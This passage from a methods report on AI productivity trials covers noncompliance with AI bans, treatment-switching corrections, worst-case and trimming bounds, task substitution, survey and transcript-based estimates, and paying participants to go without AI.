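Researchers can compare the groups as assigned, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. They can also compare all the work done with AI to all the work done without it (an "as-treated" analysis), or keep only the results of participants who followed the rules (a "per-protocol" analysis).

The four kinds of task invented earlier show how much the answers can differ. Tasks A, B, C and D take 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours without AI and 1, 3, 6 and 2 hours with it, so the true time change is −40%. Suppose a large trial has equal numbers of each kind, and developers in the no-AI condition secretly use AI on every task of one kind.

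| Analysis | They use AI on D tasks | They use AI on A tasks |
|---|---|---|
| By assignment | −14% | −37% |
| By actual use | −30% | −57% |
| Rule-followers only | −25% | −50% |

When developers use AI on the D tasks, the longest tasks drop out of the no-AI average, so AI looks less useful than it is. When they use AI on the A tasks, the shortest tasks drop out, so AI looks more useful. In both cases developers, rather than chance, have decided which tasks go into the no-AI average. Researchers can't tell from the trial's data which case applies, because they never see how long those tasks would have taken without AI.

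The comparison by assignment avoids this self-selection. In the table, it understates the effect of using AI because AI never slows a task down, so rule-breaking only makes the no-AI group faster. If developers broke the ban on tasks where AI slows them down, the no-AI group would become slower and the comparison would overstate the gain. This is a real possibility because developers in METR's first trial didn't notice that AI had slowed them down.

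### How often do people break the ban?

Whether participants obey a ban on AI seems to depend a good deal on whether they are monitored. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers who were learning Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. In their first pilot, 35% of the control group used AI despite the ban, copying out the instructions and pasting in the results. Shen and Tamkin made the ban more explicit, but about 25% of the controls in the next pilot still broke it. They then moved to a different recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, and the recordings showed no AI use among the controls in either of two further pilots.

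The recordings probably account for much of the improvement, but the new platform may also have attracted different people, and each of the later pilots had only 20 participants. METR also recorded screens and still found some AI use on no-AI tasks.

Without recordings, researchers have to infer AI use from traces. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, with or without an AI assistant built into the web page. The software logged when participants left the page and saved their answers every minute. In the control group, which had no assistant, 6% of participants left the page and showed direct signs of AI use, such as emojis or scraps of a chatbot conversation. The researchers classed another 7% as suspected users because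 their answers suddenly grew by as many words as those of people using the assistant.

The 13% total could be too low or too high. A participant who read a chatbot's answer off a phone and typed it in would have been missed because they never left the page, while one who wrote their own answer in a word processor and pasted it in could look like an AI user. These errors do not affect the main estimates, because Cruces and colleagues analyzed their results by assignment, but they would matter a great deal in an analysis that excluded suspected rule-breakers.

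Some participants also don't use the AI they are given. In the same trial, 16% of those with access to the assistant did not use it for the task, even after a tutorial on it. Cruces and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of offering AI when 84% of the group with access and about 13% of the other group used it. They expect the rule-breaking to make their estimates conservative, which is reasonable here because AI raised scores substantially.

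### What exclusion did to a workplace trial

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at a large software company. The researchers randomly assigned engineers with no real experience of Copilot either to start using it or to avoid all generative AI tools. About a quarter of the control group reported trying such tools anyway, and about a quarter of the Copilot group reported never using them. Reluctance does not explain all of the non-use, since engineers with Copilot often wrote in their daily diaries that they had spent the day in meetings or worked in code that the tool did not support.

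Butler and colleagues kept only people who had followed their instructions, filled in at least one diary and completed the closing survey. This left 106 of the original 228 engineers: 29 controls, 35 in the Copilot group and 42 existing Copilot users followed for comparison. They had balanced the randomized groups on gender and attitudes to AI, but after the exclusions, women made up 3 of the 29 controls and 10 of the 35 people in the Copilot group. They acknowledge that the exclusions affected the balance.

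With groups this small, chance may explain part of that gap. Differences in attitude are less visible and more worrying. Presumably, controls who tried AI were keener on it than most, and engineers who ignored Copilot were less keen. Excluding both would leave the Copilot group more enthusiastic about AI than the control group, making it hard to compare their attitudes or output fairly.

The trial found no statistically significant effect on engineers' automatically recorded activity, such as how much code they changed and how long they spent in their programming tools. Butler and colleagues suggest that the exclusions may have left too few people to detect one. For these measures, they could have analyzed everyone in their assigned groups, because the company's systems also recorded people who broke the rules. They did compare each group's activity with its activity in the six weeks before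 the trial. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but not a difference in how their work was changing.

Excluding a developer does less harm when researchers randomize tasks and drop all of that developer's tasks from both conditions, as METR did with the one participant who had cheated widely. The remaining tasks are still randomly assigned, and both conditions include the same developers, though the result no longer covers people like the one excluded.

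### Surgery for slipped disks

A large medical trial shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. In *Surgical vs Nonoperative Treatment for Lumbar Disk Herniation*, Weinstein, Tosteson and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned patients with a slipped disk in the lower back to surgery or to nonsurgical care, such as physical therapy and painkillers. The trial, known as SPORT, enrolled 501 patients at 13 clinics in the United States.

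Many patients in both groups did not follow their assignments. Within three months, 50% of those assigned to surgery had undergone it, and so had 30% of those assigned to other care. The trial ended up comparing a group in which 60% had surgery (140 of the 232 patients analyzed) with one in which 45% did (107 of 240).

Weinstein and colleagues measured pain on a 100-point scale and had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. After one year, patients assigned to surgery had improved by 2.8 points more than those who weren't, with a confidence interval from −2.3 to 7.8. Patients who actually had surgery had improved by 15.0 points more than those who didn't, with an interval from 10.9 to 19.2. Readers might conclude that surgery hardly helps or that it helps a lot, depending on which comparison they see.

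Neither figure is conclusive, because the patients who switched treatments differed from those who didn't. Those who switched to surgery had started with more pain and disability than those who stayed with nonsurgical care, and more of them felt they were getting worse. Patients who avoided their assigned surgery were older and better off financially, and had milder symptoms. Surgery patients might have improved more simply because they started out worse and had more room to improve. Weinstein and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured but say they cannot rule out others.

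They think the comparison by assignment underestimates the effect of surgery. That is very likely if surgery works at all, because the two groups' treatment differed so little. But the 15 points could still be too high. Readers of an AI trial would face the same problem if 60% of one group and 45% of the other used AI. One option is to estimate the effect only among compliers, the participants whose treatment followed their assignment. Encouragement designs rely on this method.

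### How cancer trials adjust for switching

In many cancer trials, control patients may switch to the new drug once their disease gets worse, partly for ethical reasons and partly because more patients will join on those terms. In *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 24*, written for the body that assesses treatments for England's National Health Service, Bell Gorrod, Latimer and Abrams (2024) recommend always comparing patients by the group they were assigned to, and reporting the result, but warn that this comparison can answer the wrong question. If control patients live longer because they switched to a drug they could not have had at that stage in ordinary care, the comparison understates the drug's benefit.

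A common correction is the rank-preserving structural failure time model, which the statisticians James Robins and Anastasios Tsiatis published in 1991. It treats the drug as stretching survival time by a constant factor $f$. A patient who lives for $T_{\text{off}}$ months off the drug and $T_{\text{on}}$ months on it would, without the drug, have lived for

$$T_0 = T_{\text{off}} + \frac{T_{\text{on}}}{f}$$

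months. Researchers do not know $f$, but they know that chance formed the two groups, so survival without the drug should be the same in both. They try different values of $f$ until it is.

Suppose patients who get the drug from the start live for 30 months on average. Control patients live for 10 months without it, then switch and live for another 10. Without the drug, the first group would have lived for $30/f$ months and the control group for $10 + 10/f$. The two are equal when $f$ is 2, which gives 15 months for both. The drug therefore doubles survival from 15 months to 30, although the comparison by assignment shows an increase of only a half, from 20 months to 30. (The full method matches the whole spread of survival times, not just the averages.)

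This correction never compares patients who switched with patients who did not, so it avoids the self-selection in SPORT's analysis by treatment received. According to *Assessing methods for dealing with treatment switching in randomised controlled trials*, a simulation study, methods of this type are meant to reduce bias by comparing the groups as randomized. The correction does not make the result more certain, so if the comparison by assignment cannot rule out that the drug has no effect, the corrected comparison cannot either.

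The rank-preserving model assumes that the drug extends survival by the same factor for every patient, no matter when they receive it (*Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up*). It is called "rank-preserving" because, under this assumption, a patient who would die before another if neither took the drug would also die first if both took it. Researchers sometimes find the assumption implausible. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods*, a reanalysis of a cancer trial, rejected the model because control patients who switched to the new drug were unlikely to benefit as much as patients who had received it from the beginning.

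The same arithmetic would work for developers who start a no-AI task without AI but later give in and use it. Suppose they work for 3 hours without AI and finish in 1 more hour with it, while the AI group takes 2.5 hours on average. If AI multiplies working speed by $f$, the tasks would have taken $2.5f$ hours without AI in the AI group and $3 + f$ hours in the no-AI group. These are equal when $f$ is 2, which gives 5 hours. The corrected time change is −50%, while the comparison by assignment (2.5 hours against 4) gives −38%.

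A constant factor is even less plausible for AI than for a cancer drug. Among the four invented tasks, AI makes D four times faster and C no faster, so D goes from the longest task to the second shortest. Developers are also likely to use AI despite the ban when they are stuck and it would help most. An hour of forbidden AI use would then replace more work than the constant factor implies, so the correction would be too small.

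Researchers can instead stop counting people at the moment they switch and give extra weight to similar people who did not. This does not require the effect to be constant, but it requires data on everything that influences both the decision to switch and the outcome. For programmers, that would include how badly stuck they were, which few trials measure. Bell Gorrod and colleagues recommend using several methods to see how much the result depends on each method's assumptions, and warn that even a relevant adjustment may not be reliable.

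AI trials could also borrow the practice of letting participants switch. A developer who won't risk spending 20 hours on a task without AI might still submit it if the ban on AI ended after two hours. If the developer hadn't finished by then, researchers would learn only that the task takes more than two hours without AI, and they would need something like the model above to estimate how much more. That is still better than leaving the task out of the trial, as long as researchers record when each developer starts using AI.

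### AI answers in search results

Banning AI was simpler when people had to open a separate tool to use it. Major search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links for many searches. METR's first trial allowed search engines, so under its rules a developer today could look up an error message and find an AI-written fix without meaning to break the ban.

Economists call this problem substitution, which means the control group doesn't get the treatment but gets something close to it elsewhere. For programmers, the substitute can be very close to the treatment. Engineers in Butler and colleagues' trial commonly used AI in place of web searches, and one described learning a new testing tool by talking with AI instead of reading documentation and forum posts.

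Suppose a set of tasks takes 5 hours on average without any AI, 4.5 hours with AI answers in search results, and 3 hours with a full set of AI tools. If the control group reads the AI answers in search results, the trial will show that the full set of tools cuts time by 33% instead of 40%. A company deciding whether to buy coding tools may want the 33% figure, because its programmers will have search engines either way, but somebody estimating AI's total contribution to programming needs the 40% figure.

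Cruces and colleagues avoided the problem by telling both groups not to consult any outside source. That works for a business problem that includes all the necessary information. But programmers relied on web searches long before generative AI, so banning search would make the no-AI condition harder than their ordinary work was even before AI. A better rule for them is to allow search but turn off or block the AI answers, and to check in the recordings that they stayed off.

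### When the work is unfinished

AI users may finish tasks that the control group cannot. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, participants had 35 minutes for two tasks, and 90% of the AI group finished both, compared with 60% of the controls. Several controls got stuck on ordinary Python features unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about Python for the main study. In that study, all 26 AI users finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 controls.

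The hints made sense because Shen and Tamkin wanted to know how well people learned Trio. In a productivity trial, such hints would give the control group some of the help that AI provides, making AI's effect look smaller. This may be why AI users were significantly faster in the pilot but not in the main study, although a pilot with 20 people is weak evidence.

If a control participant has not finished when a 35-minute time limit runs out, we at least know that the task would have taken them longer than that. This is enough to find the group's median, the time by which half of its members have finished, as long as at least half finish. With four unfinished results out of 26, the median is the same whether those four people needed another five minutes or another five hours. The average would depend on how much longer they needed, and leaving them out would make the control group look faster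 than it was.

Developers working on their own projects can also put off a no-AI task indefinitely, as the METR participant who finished none of their no-AI tasks may have done. Such a task has no completion time, so researchers have to decide what to assume about it.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about why tasks are missing. Researchers fill in the missing outcomes with the most extreme values possible, first in AI's favor and then against it. Apart from chance error, the true effect must lie between the two results. These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who developed the approach.

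In a hypothetical trial with 100 tasks in each condition, developers finish 90 of the AI tasks, averaging 2.0 hours each, and 72 of the no-AI tasks, averaging 2.2 hours each. Among finished tasks, the average time is 9% lower with AI.

Completion time has no natural maximum, so the researchers must choose one. Suppose they are sure that no task would take more than 10 hours in either condition. The finished AI tasks took 180 hours, so the average for all 100 AI tasks is 1.8 hours if the ten unfinished ones would have taken no time, and 2.8 hours if they would have taken 10 hours each. The same calculation for the no-AI tasks, 28 of which were unfinished, gives an average between about 1.6 and 4.4 hours. In the best case for AI, the average time changes by −59% (1.8 hours with AI and 4.4 without). In the worst case, it changes by +77% (2.8 hours with AI and about 1.6 without).

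This range is too wide to tell us much, and a limit of 20 hours would widen it to between −75% and +140%. Records of abandoned work can narrow it. If developers had spent at least three hours on each of the 28 unfinished no-AI tasks before giving up, each would have taken at least three hours to complete. The no-AI average would then be at least 2.4 hours, and the upper end of the range would fall from +77% to +16%. Tasks that developers never started would not narrow the range in this way.

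Worst-case bounds on the effect of AI can be wide even when the two groups finish at nearly the same rate. In Cruces and colleagues' trial, 64% of the people assigned to AI and 66% of the controls completed the experiment. The main outcome was a score from 0 to 10. Because 36% of the scores are missing in one group and 34% in the other, the bounds are 7 points apart.

### Trimming bounds

The economist David Lee showed how one further assumption, called monotonicity, can narrow the range a great deal. The assumption is that developers would finish with AI any task they would finish without it. Lee's method, called trimming, gives bounds for the tasks that developers would finish in either condition.

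In the example, developers finished 72 of the 100 no-AI tasks. Under monotonicity, they would have finished all of those with AI too. Chance formed the groups, so the AI group should also contain about 72 tasks that developers would finish either way. It has 90 finished tasks, and the other 18 must be ones that developers finished only because they had AI. Nobody can tell which 18 they are, so the method tries both extremes:

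- If they are the 18 longest, which average 4.0 hours, the remaining 72 took 180 − 72 = 108 hours, an average of 1.5 hours.
- If they are the 18 shortest, which average 0.5 hours, the remaining 72 took 180 − 9 = 171 hours, an average of 2.375 hours.

The comparable no-AI tasks took 2.2 hours on average, so the time change for tasks that developers would finish with or without AI is between −32% and +8%.

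| Assumption | Tasks covered | Time change |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks are like finished ones in the same condition | All 100% | −9% |
| AI never prevents a task from being finished | The 72% finished either way | −32% to +8% |
| Every task takes between 0 and 10 hours | All 100% | −59% to +77% |

These ranges account only for missing tasks. The bounds here already include zero, and a confidence interval around them would be wider because the averages also contain chance error.

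Trimming also leaves out the tasks that developers would finish only with AI, which may be where AI is most useful. These tasks have no completion time without AI, so researchers cannot express the benefit as a time change, but they can report it separately as output. AI raised the number of finished tasks by 25%, from 72 to 90, and this comparison by assignment has no missing data.

If developers forecast how long each task will take, researchers can often tighten the bounds by grouping tasks by forecast, trimming within each group and averaging the results. If the no-AI condition mainly loses tasks with long forecasts, most of the trimming will happen among the long tasks, as it should. Researchers can't do this for tasks that developers withheld, because those never received a forecast.

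### When monotonicity fails

The assumption fails if AI causes developers to abandon tasks they would otherwise have finished. An AI tool might introduce many errors into a simple change, or a developer might start an agent and never check the result. Suppose that ten of the 72 finished no-AI tasks would have gone unfinished with AI. Then developers would finish only 62 of those tasks both with and without AI, and researchers would have to trim tasks from both groups by an amount they can't determine from the data. The true time change for those 62 tasks could lie outside the range of −32% to +8%.

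Similar completion rates do not prove that the assumption holds. In Cruces and colleagues' trial, the rates differed by only two percentage points, so trimming would remove about 3% of the controls who finished, and the bounds would be narrow. But participants with AI had to complete a tutorial before the task, and some may have quit because of the extra work, while some controls may have quit because the task was too hard. If so, the two groups lost different kinds of people in nearly equal numbers.

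Cruces and colleagues checked for this and found that the people who finished had similar characteristics in both conditions and, within each education group, resembled those who had quit. That makes a serious bias less likely, but it cannot rule out differences in unmeasured traits such as patience. Trimming would suit METR's second trial better, since its developers mostly had trouble finishing no-AI tasks, and being allowed to use AI gave them little reason to abandon a task.

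### Participants who try less hard, or harder

Participants who follow the rules and finish every task can still distort the result. Those who resent going without AI may work more slowly or carelessly, an effect the social scientists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell called resentful demoralization. They also described the opposite effect, compensatory rivalry, in which people in the control group work harder to show that they can do without the treatment.

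If tasks take 3 hours with AI and 5 hours without it at normal effort, AI reduces task time by 40%. The estimated reduction would be 45% if control participants were demoralized and took 10% longer, or 33% if they tried to outperform AI and took 10% less time. Bounds and adjustments for switching cannot correct this bias, because no outcome is missing and nobody has switched.

Developers who have used AI every day for a year seem more likely to be demoralized by working without it than motivated to compete, and METR's participants described working without it as unpleasant. Demoralization would make AI look better than it is, the opposite of the bias from withheld tasks. The size of this effect is unknown. Both groups in Shen and Tamkin's study reported high enjoyment of the work, but participants had signed up for a single session of about an hour at a flat fee of $150, so they had less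 to resent than a developer who gives up AI on half of their real work for months.

Researchers can reduce resentment by making the no-AI condition fairer. Cruces and colleagues paid participants according to performance, but ranked them only against others in the same condition with the same level of education, so controls did not compete with people who had AI. They also let controls try the assistant at the end, and 62% were interested. Screen recordings can show whether people in one condition take more breaks, and short questionnaires after each task can show whether they are more frustrated, though neither measures effort directly.

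Whether lost morale counts as an error depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. A company considering taking AI away from its programmers should want to include the effect of lost morale, because its own staff would probably resent the change too. An estimate of how much AI itself speeds up programming should exclude time lost to low morale.

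## Is "the same work without AI" still a clear comparison?

Suppose every developer joins the trial, submits every task, follows the rules and works equally hard in both conditions. Researchers still have to decide which tasks to compare, and AI changes which tasks people do. A developer who can build a small tool in an hour with AI will build some that nobody would have spent ten hours building without it.

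### One developer, two sets of tasks

A developer has a 40-hour week and a long list of bugs. Each bug takes 4 hours to fix without AI and 3 hours with it. The developer could also build dashboards (web pages that chart a project's data). Each dashboard takes 10 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. Colleagues can use up to ten new dashboards a week. Each of those ten is worth 0.4 of a bug fix, and any more are worth nothing.

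Without AI, an hour on bugs produces 0.25 of a bug fix and an hour on dashboards is worth only 0.04 of one, so the developer fixes ten bugs in 40 hours and builds no dashboards. With AI, an hour on dashboards is worth 0.4 of a bug fix and an hour on bugs produces 0.33, so the developer builds ten dashboards in 10 hours and fixes ten bugs in the other 30.

| What researchers compare | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
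|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks (ten bugs) | 40 hours | 30 hours | 1.33x in speed |
| Time for the new tasks (ten bugs, ten dashboards) | 140 hours | 40 hours | 3.5x in speed |
| Value of a 40-hour week, in bug fixes | 10 | 14 | 1.4x in value |

The two speed gains correspond to time changes of −25% and −71%. Both are correct, but 3.5x is a poor measure of how much anyone benefits. It includes 90 hours saved on dashboards that together are worth as much as four bug fixes, and the developer could have made those fixes in 16 hours without AI.

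### Old and new baskets

Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living. When a good becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, so the measured fall in prices depends on whether statisticians price the old basket of goods (a Laspeyres index) or the new one (a Paasche index). *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) treats the hours a task takes as its price, so AI acts like a price cut.

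Let $t_j^0$ and $t_j^1$ be the hours that task $j$ takes without and with AI, and $x_j^0$ and $x_j^1$ the number of times the worker does it in each case. Then, under certain assumptions,

$$\frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0} \;\le\; \text{gain in value} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1}.$$

The left side is the speed gain on the old tasks and the right side is the speed gain on the new ones. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) takes this result from the economist Alexander Konüs's work on the cost of living. With AI, the developer could do 1.33 times as many of the old tasks in a week, so whatever they choose instead must be worth at least 1.33 times as much as the old week's work. Without AI, they could have completed 1/3.5 of each new task, but they preferred to fix bugs, so the new week's work must be worth at most 3.5 times as much as the old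 week's.

This argument assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and know how much AI helps with each. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. But developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped them. If people switch to tasks that AI only seems to speed up, the speed gain could be smaller on those tasks than on their old ones.

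The value gain is close to the lower limit with the dashboards, but it can be further away. In one of METR's examples, a worker needs a balance of documents and code changes. A document takes an hour either way, but AI cuts a code change from five hours to one. The speed gain is 1.67x on the old tasks and 3x on the new ones, and the value gain is 2.24x.

METR calls low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". For example, either Cunningham or Whitfill began building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken him months now takes minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that he never valued them much.

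### Which tasks end up in a trial?

Developers in METR's trials chose tasks knowing that a coin flip would decide whether they could use AI. METR thinks this probably produced a mix somewhere between the old and new baskets of tasks. With a coin flip, a dashboard takes 5.5 hours on average, which is too long for something worth 0.4 of a bug fix. Another task might be worth 0.9 of a bug fix and take 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. Without AI, the developer would skip this task because fixing bugs is a better use of time. With the coin flip, it takes 3 hours on average and becomes a slightly better use of time than fixing a bug. The trial would therefore include this task but no dashboards, so its result would not describe either the old working week or the new one.

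Randomizing developers instead of tasks would let each group choose its own work. In the example, the AI group would produce the value of 14 bug fixes a week and the other group the value of 10, which gives the 1.4x directly. But to measure this, researchers would have to know what a dashboard is worth. If they counted finished tasks instead, they would report a gain of 2x, from 20 tasks against 10.

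### Differences in quality and overlapping hours

Even a single task may not produce the same result in both conditions. If a bug fix takes 3 hours with AI instead of 4, but a colleague has to spend an extra hour reviewing it, the team has saved no time, yet the trial would still record a 25% time saving. This is a realistic worry, since *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that coding agents led to longer reviews and more revisions. The trial can also understate the benefit of AI if developers use it to add worthwhile tests that they would otherwise have skipped.

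Completion times also become ambiguous when developers run several agents at once. Suppose a developer spends an hour supervising three agents, each on a task that would take 90 minutes by hand. That is 4.5 hours of work in one hour, a time change of −78%. If the developer records an hour for each task, the trial will count three hours instead of one, and the measured time change will be only −33%.

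Randomizing tasks also allows work on one task to interrupt another. A developer might work on a no-AI task while agents handle the others, and stop every few minutes to check on them. The no-AI task then takes longer, which breaks the requirement that giving AI to one task does not affect the time another takes. Researchers can avoid some of this by giving everyone one fixed task and counting only active human time, as METR did in its later pilot.

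### Asking people about speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. Three questions about value gave lower medians, between 1.4x and 2x. One was how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. For the developer with the dashboards, the right answer is 56 hours, the time needed to fix 14 bugs, which gives 1.4x.

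The speed answers were higher, as the theory predicts, though METR was surprised that the gap was not larger. It had expected cases like an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI helps with nothing else, that person's speed gain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even if the website matters little.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have unusual views about AI. Its own staff, who knew about the mistaken beliefs in the first trial, reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed a value gain of at least 10x on two or more questions. It found public work for only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

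Respondents also estimated that AI was already raising the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial, which was running that month, expected a similar gain in speed, but AI slowed them down. Although the two groups answered different questions, the comparison gives little reason to trust the respondents' estimate of 2x for March 2026.

People may not have in mind the tasks that a question asks about. In a poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with AI on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think instead of the mix of tasks they take on now that they have AI, which would inflate their answers. Anthropic also expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

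### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, Amy Deng of METR (2026) replaced the no-AI condition with an AI model's estimate. Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff members in January 2026. A model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. Deng divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute period once even if they were working with several agents.

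The resulting speed gains ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the largest gain averaged 2.3 main agents running at once, while everyone else averaged 1.5 or fewer. Running more agents might raise productivity, but this person also used Claude Code for over 11 hours on a typical active day, so their work probably differed in other ways.

This method depends on the model's estimates being right, and Deng could check them against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and were more often too long than too short. Even perfect estimates would measure the speed gain only on tasks done with AI, including tasks people would not have done without it. In a small sample of one staff member's work, Deng found that such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. Meetings and other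 work done without AI lower the overall gain further. For example, someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the rest has an overall gain of 2.5x. Deng therefore treats the results as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It looked for days on which one of 41 core contributors produced work estimated to take an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. The share of such days rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. If the estimates were accurate, these days would be strong evidence of help from AI, because no one can do that much unaided work in a day. But for a typical code change, the highest of three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The upward trend is more reliable than the 8% figure, because a model that always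 overestimates would do so in both years. The trend could still be misleading if code has become wordier and the models overestimate the time needed to write longer code.

### Inferring productivity from the amount of code

Thomas Kwa of METR, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), needed neither transcripts nor time estimates. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa used those years as the comparison and an economic formula to turn code into research output. In the simplest version, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else they do, such as planning experiments. If coding took up a share $\beta$ of their time before AI, and the amount of code has grown by a factor $M$ while other work has stayed the same, then output has grown by

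$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ equal to one half, eight times as much code means 2.83 times as much output.

The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Kwa's more general version lets this vary through a number $\sigma$, which is higher when extra code can more easily make up for a lack of other work:

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + 1-\beta\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}},$$

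where $g$ is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding. For eight times as much code, the answer hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding 23 times faster to produce that much, which frees many hours for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough. The two cases lead to almost the same output.

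This stability does not last as $M$ grows. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) quotes a later figure from the company's share prospectus. It puts the amount of code engineers contributed per day in the third quarter of 2026 at over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may count code differently, but putting each into Kwa's equations gives the following gains in output.

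| How well code substitutes for other work | 8 times the code | 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 2.7x | 3.7x |
| Moderately ($\sigma = 1$) | 2.8x | 6.7x |
| Well ($\sigma = 2$) | 2.9x | 12.2x |

At 45 times the code, the 3.7x figure requires engineers to spend about 4% of their time coding, and the 12.2x figure requires about 96%. Neither share seems likely, so recording how they spend their time would narrow the range considerably.

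Kwa's method also assumes that people divide their time sensibly and that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In METR's first trial, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task (Kwa's confidence interval) when they could use AI. Kwa still thinks the gain at Anthropic is probably above 2x, with 2.5x a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds a gain of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, engineers are producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. The simple formula then gives a gain of 1.6x.

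Researchers can also compare a company's overall progress with its own past. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. That attribution requires a judgment about how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and it does not measure any individual engineer's productivity gain.

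## Can people be paid to go without AI, or assigned by preference?

A developer who refuses to give up AI for $50 an hour might agree to do it for $500. Economists call the smallest payment for which a person would give something up that person's willingness to accept. A trial that pays everyone the same amount includes only people whose willingness to accept is at or below that amount, so raising the pay widens the sample.

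### What higher pay buys

Suppose researchers invite 100 developers to a one-month trial and promise a payment to those randomly assigned to work without AI. Forty would accept $500, and AI saves them 10% of their working time. Another 30 want up to $2,000, and AI saves them 20%. A further 20 want up to $10,000, and AI saves them 40%. The last ten would refuse any sum a study could offer, and AI saves them 60%. If everyone has the same amount of work, the true saving across all 100 is 24%.

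| Payment | Developers who join | Saving the trial finds | Cost of paying half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 40 | 10% | $10,000 |
| $2,000 | 70 | 14% | $70,000 |
| $10,000 | 90 | 20% | $450,000 |

Comparing the rows also shows how much time AI saves the developers who join only for a higher payment. If 70 developers save an average of 14.3%, and 40 of them save 10%, the 30 who joined for the higher payment save 20%. To learn this, researchers have to offer different payments to randomly chosen groups. METR's pay cut could not show it, because it applied to everyone. If researchers raised the offer only for people who had refused, developers would learn to hold out for more.

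The last column rises much faster than the sample size, because everyone in the no-AI condition receives the payment that the most reluctant participant requires. METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, since the extra effort of doing the same task without AI will keep growing.

Higher pay raises the estimate only if the people who demand the most money are also those who save the most time with AI. Some may demand more because they find work without AI tedious. Higher pay also makes cheating more tempting, because a developer could accept $10,000 to work without AI and then secretly use it.

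### The salary question in METR's survey

In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for one month. If that means 29% of one month's pay, it comes to $2,900 for somebody who earns $10,000 a month.

The answer is consistent with the lower end of the value gains that respondents reported. If AI makes a person's work 1.4 times as valuable, losing it removes 29% of that value, because 1 − 1/1.4 is about 0.29. METR also sees a broad consistency between the averages but considers the evidence weak, for several reasons:

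- It did not know respondents' salaries. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated them from each person's employer and location, and METR checked only some of the estimates.
- The answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their entire estimated wage.
- Employers, rather than employees, receive most of the value of faster work. An employee on a fixed salary might pay little for a tool that doubles their output.
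- Money is worth less to people who already have plenty of it, so equal sacrifices do not imply equal benefits.

METR calls the survey answers "willingness to accept" but describes them as what people would pay to keep AI. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to keep it, so a trial might have to offer participants more than the survey suggests.

The question was also hypothetical. If METR repeated it, it would consider giving respondents some chance of actually losing AI for a month. It would also ask employers what they would accept, and ask workers about other tools for comparison, possibly the internet or calendar systems. If people also said they would give up a quarter of their salary to keep a calendar, the 29% would be much weaker evidence of how much they value AI.

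### How a random price makes honesty pay

A real chance of losing AI gives people a reason to think about their answer, but they might still exaggerate in the hope of a larger payment. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes this incentive. For a month without AI, it would work like this:

1. The developer states the smallest payment they would accept.
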